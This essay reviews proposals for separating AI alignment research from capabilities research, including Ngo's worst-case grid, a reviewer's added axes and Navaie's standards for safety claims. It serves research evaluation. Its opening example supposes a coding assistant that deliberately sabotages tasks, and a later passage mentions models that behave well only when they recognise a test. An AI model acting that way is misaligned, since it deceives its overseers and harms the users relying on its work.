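Ngo's 2024 essay proposes two features that people who want to prevent a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI should look for in research. One is a focus on the worst case. Most machine learning research improves average performance, while alignment researchers mainly want to prevent a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model expects nobody to notice.

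Suppose a coding assistant is given a million tasks, completes 90% of them, and deliberately sabotages 10 of the rest. Raising its success rate to 95% would give customers 50,000 more finished tasks but might not prevent any of the sabotage. Preventing all the sabotage would raise the success rate by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, so a team that tracked only that rate wouldn't notice the improvement.

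Ngo compares this to computer security. Ideally, every software engineer would build in security from the start, and it wouldn't need to be a separate field. In practice, building secure systems takes different skills, and companies rarely do it unless a team's main job is security. He expects companies to sacrifice worst-case performance for average performance in the same way.

The other feature is an attempt to understand how cognition works, which is a scientific aim rather than an engineering one. Ngo divides the science further by borrowing a distinction from psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists could study only what people and animals do, not what goes on in their minds. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that learned responses could not explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. Psychologists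 eventually began to study behaviour and thought together.

Ngo thinks machine learning is where psychology was in the 1950s. Most researchers study how training data shapes a model's behaviour and assume that the model follows a set of rules of thumb. This approach works for narrow tasks, but he argues that when a model behaves consistently across many tasks, its behaviour is hard to predict without knowing what is going on inside it.

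A problem with testing connects the two features. To show with 95% confidence, by tests alone, that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, a researcher needs about three million runs without a failure. Even those runs are no use if the model recognises tests and behaves well in them. A researcher who understood what the model was trying to do would not have to wait for the failure to appear.

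Ngo combines the features in a grid, with "pessimistic-case" as a step between average and worst:

| | Average-case | Pessimistic-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

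*Defining alignment research* classifies work near the top left corner as capabilities research and work near the bottom right as alignment research. Other work falls on a spectrum between the two, except applications research, which is neither.

Counting each move right or down as one step gives a rough ranking. RLHF is one step from scaling and three from agent foundations. Adversarial robustness and scalable oversight are two steps from each. Mechanistic interpretability is three steps from scaling and one from agent foundations. Ngo doesn't count steps, and they may not be equal in size, but a spectrum like this lets a funder prefer interpretability to RLHF without having to label either one purely safety or purely capabilities work.

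Ngo admits the placements are subjective. For instance, he puts adversarial robustness under engineering because the best remedies seem unprincipled to him, even though researchers have done a lot of rigorous science on why small changes to an input can fool a model.

A more serious problem is that work closer to the alignment corner isn't necessarily more useful. The reader who wanted to sort by goals saw no particular need for people to move from scalable oversight to agent foundations, and suspected that the move might do harm. Ngo agreed that a project's place on the spectrum should also reflect how feasible it is. But judging feasibility requires a forecast, and the grid was supposed to avoid forecasts. Work in the alignment corner might also advance capabilities, which is why MIRI kept its work on agent foundations private.

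### Further axes

A later reviewer of Ngo's essay, who works on theories of agents, thought it was pointing in the right direction. The reviewer reworded both of its criteria and added two:

- *Mechanism or surface.* Research should explain why something happens. A paper can look inside a model and still be superficial, for example if it reports only that changing one setting improves performance.
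- *Robust or fragile.* Fragile methods are good enough when people can afford failures and fix each one as it appears. Robust methods are for cases where even one failure is too many. The reviewer prefers this to "worst-case" and "average-case" because it isn't clear which situations the average covers.
- *Two bodies or one.* Alignment is a relation between AI systems and people, and people are confused about what they want. Research should therefore cover the human side too, ideally with one theory of agents that applies to both.
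- *Precise or vague.* Mathematical statements are better than informal ones, although precision isn't enough by itself. Scaling laws are precise and don't explain the mechanism behind them.

The reviewer concedes that deep, robust and precise work also helps capabilities, but argues that shallow and fragile methods are often enough to make AI more capable and unlikely to be enough to align it. Research that relies on such methods is therefore the worse choice.

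This argument is better than claiming that some corner of the grid is safe, because it doesn't depend on finding research that only helps alignment. But it assumes that alignment is hard, so someone who expects ordinary engineering to be enough has no reason to accept the ranking.

### Standards for safety claims

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, also begins with worst cases but draws a different distinction, between mainstream researchers, who show what a system can do, and safety researchers, who have to show what it will not do even when someone tries to make it.

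Navaie treats these as independent. A team might look for dangerous behaviour but report only the average success rate of its attacks, from which readers can learn little about the worst ones. Another might study the worst cases but publish only those the system handled well. The model for doing both properly is aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie offers that figure as an analogy and not a target, because nobody has the accident records or the list of possible failures needed to set a comparable number for AI. The lesson is that the standard of evidence should rise as the possible harm gets worse.

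Navaie turns this into eight principles. Researchers should:

1. publish their plans in advance and release their code and data
2. report failures, funding and conflicts of interest
3. claim no more than the evidence supports
4. have an independent team try to break any major safety result
5. maintain their data and models so that others can use them
6. publish critiques alongside the paper
7. keep a record of what they don't know
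8. label speculation as speculation

A reviewer scores a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle. In a trial on eight alignment papers, raters agreed with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is encouraging, since none of the surveys of safety research published a figure for agreement between raters, but eight papers is a very small sample.

The scores measure how well researchers support a safety claim, but not whether their work is safety research. A team that found a faster way to train models could follow nearly every principle. The first principle could even work against differential progress, since it calls for the open release of material that may help everyone build stronger systems. Navaie allows exceptions if researchers list what they have withheld, explain why, and say how others could get access and when they will reconsider the decision.

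Navaie also checked ten published papers to see whether they reported worst-case or adversarial results. All three papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation did, and so did the one on robustness. None of the four on RLHF or the two on mechanistic interpretability did. Some of this pattern follows from the subjects, because red-teaming means looking for worst cases.

None of the ten papers cited an independent check of its main claim, which is a more telling result. If 28% of all alignment papers had such a check, a random sample of ten would include none only about 4% of the time. Navaie coded the ten papers alone, and a larger study with two coders is under way.

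### One test for every proposal

The table applies each proposal to the five kinds of work. An asterisk marks a placement on the grid that Ngo did not make but that seems to follow from his definitions. Navaie's row gives pilot results where they exist. The remaining entries are judgements that a proposal's supporters might dispute.

| Proposal | RLHF | Process supervision | Mechanistic interpretability | Adversarial robustness | Evaluations of dangerous capabilities |
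|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the ideal | Task reliability | Task reliability | Mostly takeover avoidance | Depends on the attack | Depends on the ability |
| Researcher's goal | Depends on the researcher | Depends on the researcher | Often unclear | Usually neither | Neither |
| Effect and incentives | Disputed effect, well rewarded | Disputed effect, well rewarded | Probably helps, less well rewarded | Helps against misuse, well rewarded | Helps if someone acts on the results |
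| Measured separation | Mostly fails on popular benchmarks | Depends on the measure | Doesn't apply | Passes for jailbreaks | Doesn't fit |
| Ngo's grid | Nearer capabilities | Halfway* | Nearer alignment | Halfway | Nearer alignment* |
| Reviewer's axes | Surface, fragile | Surface, fragile | Mechanism, but only about the AI | Aims to be robust, often shallow | Surface |
| Worst cases reported (Navaie) | 0 of 4 papers | No figure | 0 of 2 papers | 1 of 1 paper | 3 of 3 papers, including red-teaming |

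Most of the proposals put RLHF closer to capabilities than interpretability is. Ngo may even have placed RLHF too far from capabilities in 2024. He put it in the pessimistic-case column, but OpenAI mainly judged InstructGPT by how often labelers preferred its answers, which is an average. By that measure, RLHF belongs in the same corner as scaling.

Process supervision's place on the grid depends on the paper. As a form of oversight, it belongs in the middle. But Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI measured how many mathematics problems it helped a model get right, which is average-case engineering. Uesato and colleagues also counted correct answers that rested on wrong reasoning, which is closer to a search for hidden failures. Process supervision passes the measured-separation test in Uesato's study but fails it in Lightman's. The grid and the test both work better on individual papers than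 on whole techniques.

Mechanistic interpretability does well on the grid because it studies cognition, but neither of the interpretability papers in Navaie's pilot reported a worst case. Although two papers are too few to show that Ngo placed the field wrongly, they do show that a paper can have one of his two features without the other. A paper that explains how a model usually computes something may not help with the rare occasions when the model does something terrible.

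How to classify work on adversarial robustness depends on the threat. Making a car's camera recognise a road sign with a sticker on it is task reliability. Stopping criminals from getting round a model's refusals protects against misuse, which Jha and colleagues put under social judiciousness. Neither has much to do with whether the model has aims of its own. Companies have good reasons to pay for both, which under thomasw's second question counts against spending charitable money on either kind of work, however useful it is.

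Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are the hardest to classify. Knowing how to make a weapon is a capability, so a good test of that knowledge should correlate strongly with general capability. Someone who demanded separation would therefore reject a good test. The grid has the opposite problem. It places these evaluations near the alignment corner because they study behaviour and look for the most harmful thing a model could do, although they don't examine what the model is trying to do. *PSA* counts them as indirect work, outside alignment. They are best described as measuring a risk, which doesn't fit anywhere on the spectrum from capabilities to alignment.

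### Scientific depth and integrity

By August 2026, Ngo had stopped trying to repair the distinction. He writes in *What just happened?* that he spent some time on it and concluded that the term "alignment research" had become too corrupted to serve as a rallying cry. He considers "AI safety" even worse, and useful now mainly as a name for a social group. He still thinks the alignment problem is real and extremely important. In a separate forum comment, he says people should have asked much earlier whether anyone could draw a line clear enough "to figure out who to ostracize".

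He now thinks research is reliably valuable to the extent that it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have integrity. He adds some principles for meeting this standard. Researchers should choose as if they were deciding for many people besides themselves, which would make them less willing to join a harmful company in the hope of limiting the harm. They should say publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. They should also sometimes be willing to move away from money, prestige or power.

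In the comments, Marks disputes Ngo's idea of good science. He thinks practical applications are a good test of which insights are real, and that Ngo overrates people's ability to recognise progress by argument alone. He points out that Ngo often praises interpretability, while many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of illusory progress.

Ngo replies that he admires certain early work on how networks compute things, but not the typical interpretability paper. He doesn't want to forbid questions about capabilities. He is happy with research on "double descent", a puzzling pattern in how models' errors change as the models grow, although he calls it much more relevant to capabilities. He values curiosity about surprising facts, whereas engineers mostly ask whether something will work soon. He also says he now understands why a field can take decades to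 recognise a breakthrough.

That last point may be true, but it makes scientific depth a poor guide for a funder who has to decide this year. Ngo himself wrote in 2024 that scientific understanding of deep learning was too broad a standard, because most research on optimisers would just produce better optimisers. His double descent example suggests that he now accepts this drawback. If so, scientific depth is a reason to stop trying to separate safety work from capabilities work rather than a way to do it.

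Integrity is similarly open to dispute. Ngo warns against judging it by generosity or personal sacrifice, and cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who gave to effective altruist causes and was convicted of fraud. He considers criticism of powerful people much stronger evidence of integrity, especially when few others are speaking up. But outsiders can easily misjudge integrity, as Ngo did when he criticised Amodei over the scaling laws paper and then had to retract the criticism. Quiet refusals are also hard to see, as Kulveit complained.

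The new standards are also in some tension with Ngo's earlier objection to sorting by motive. In 2024 he argued that people should judge the research and not the motives behind it, and that it would be absurd to have to look up a stranger before knowing whether a paper was alignment research. Integrity concerns whether people's conduct matches what they say, so it differs from having the right motives, but a stranger's paper doesn't reveal it either. Nobody can use the new standards to classify any of the five kinds of work without knowing who did the research and how.

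Ngo's request that people state what their decisions depend on is easier to apply, because readers can check whether a researcher has done so even if they disagree about AI risk or the nature of science. For example, an RLHF researcher could have written in 2017 that the work would be a mistake if it set off a boom in chatbots before better methods of oversight were ready. Readers in 2023 could then have asked whether that had happened and what the researcher planned to do about it.
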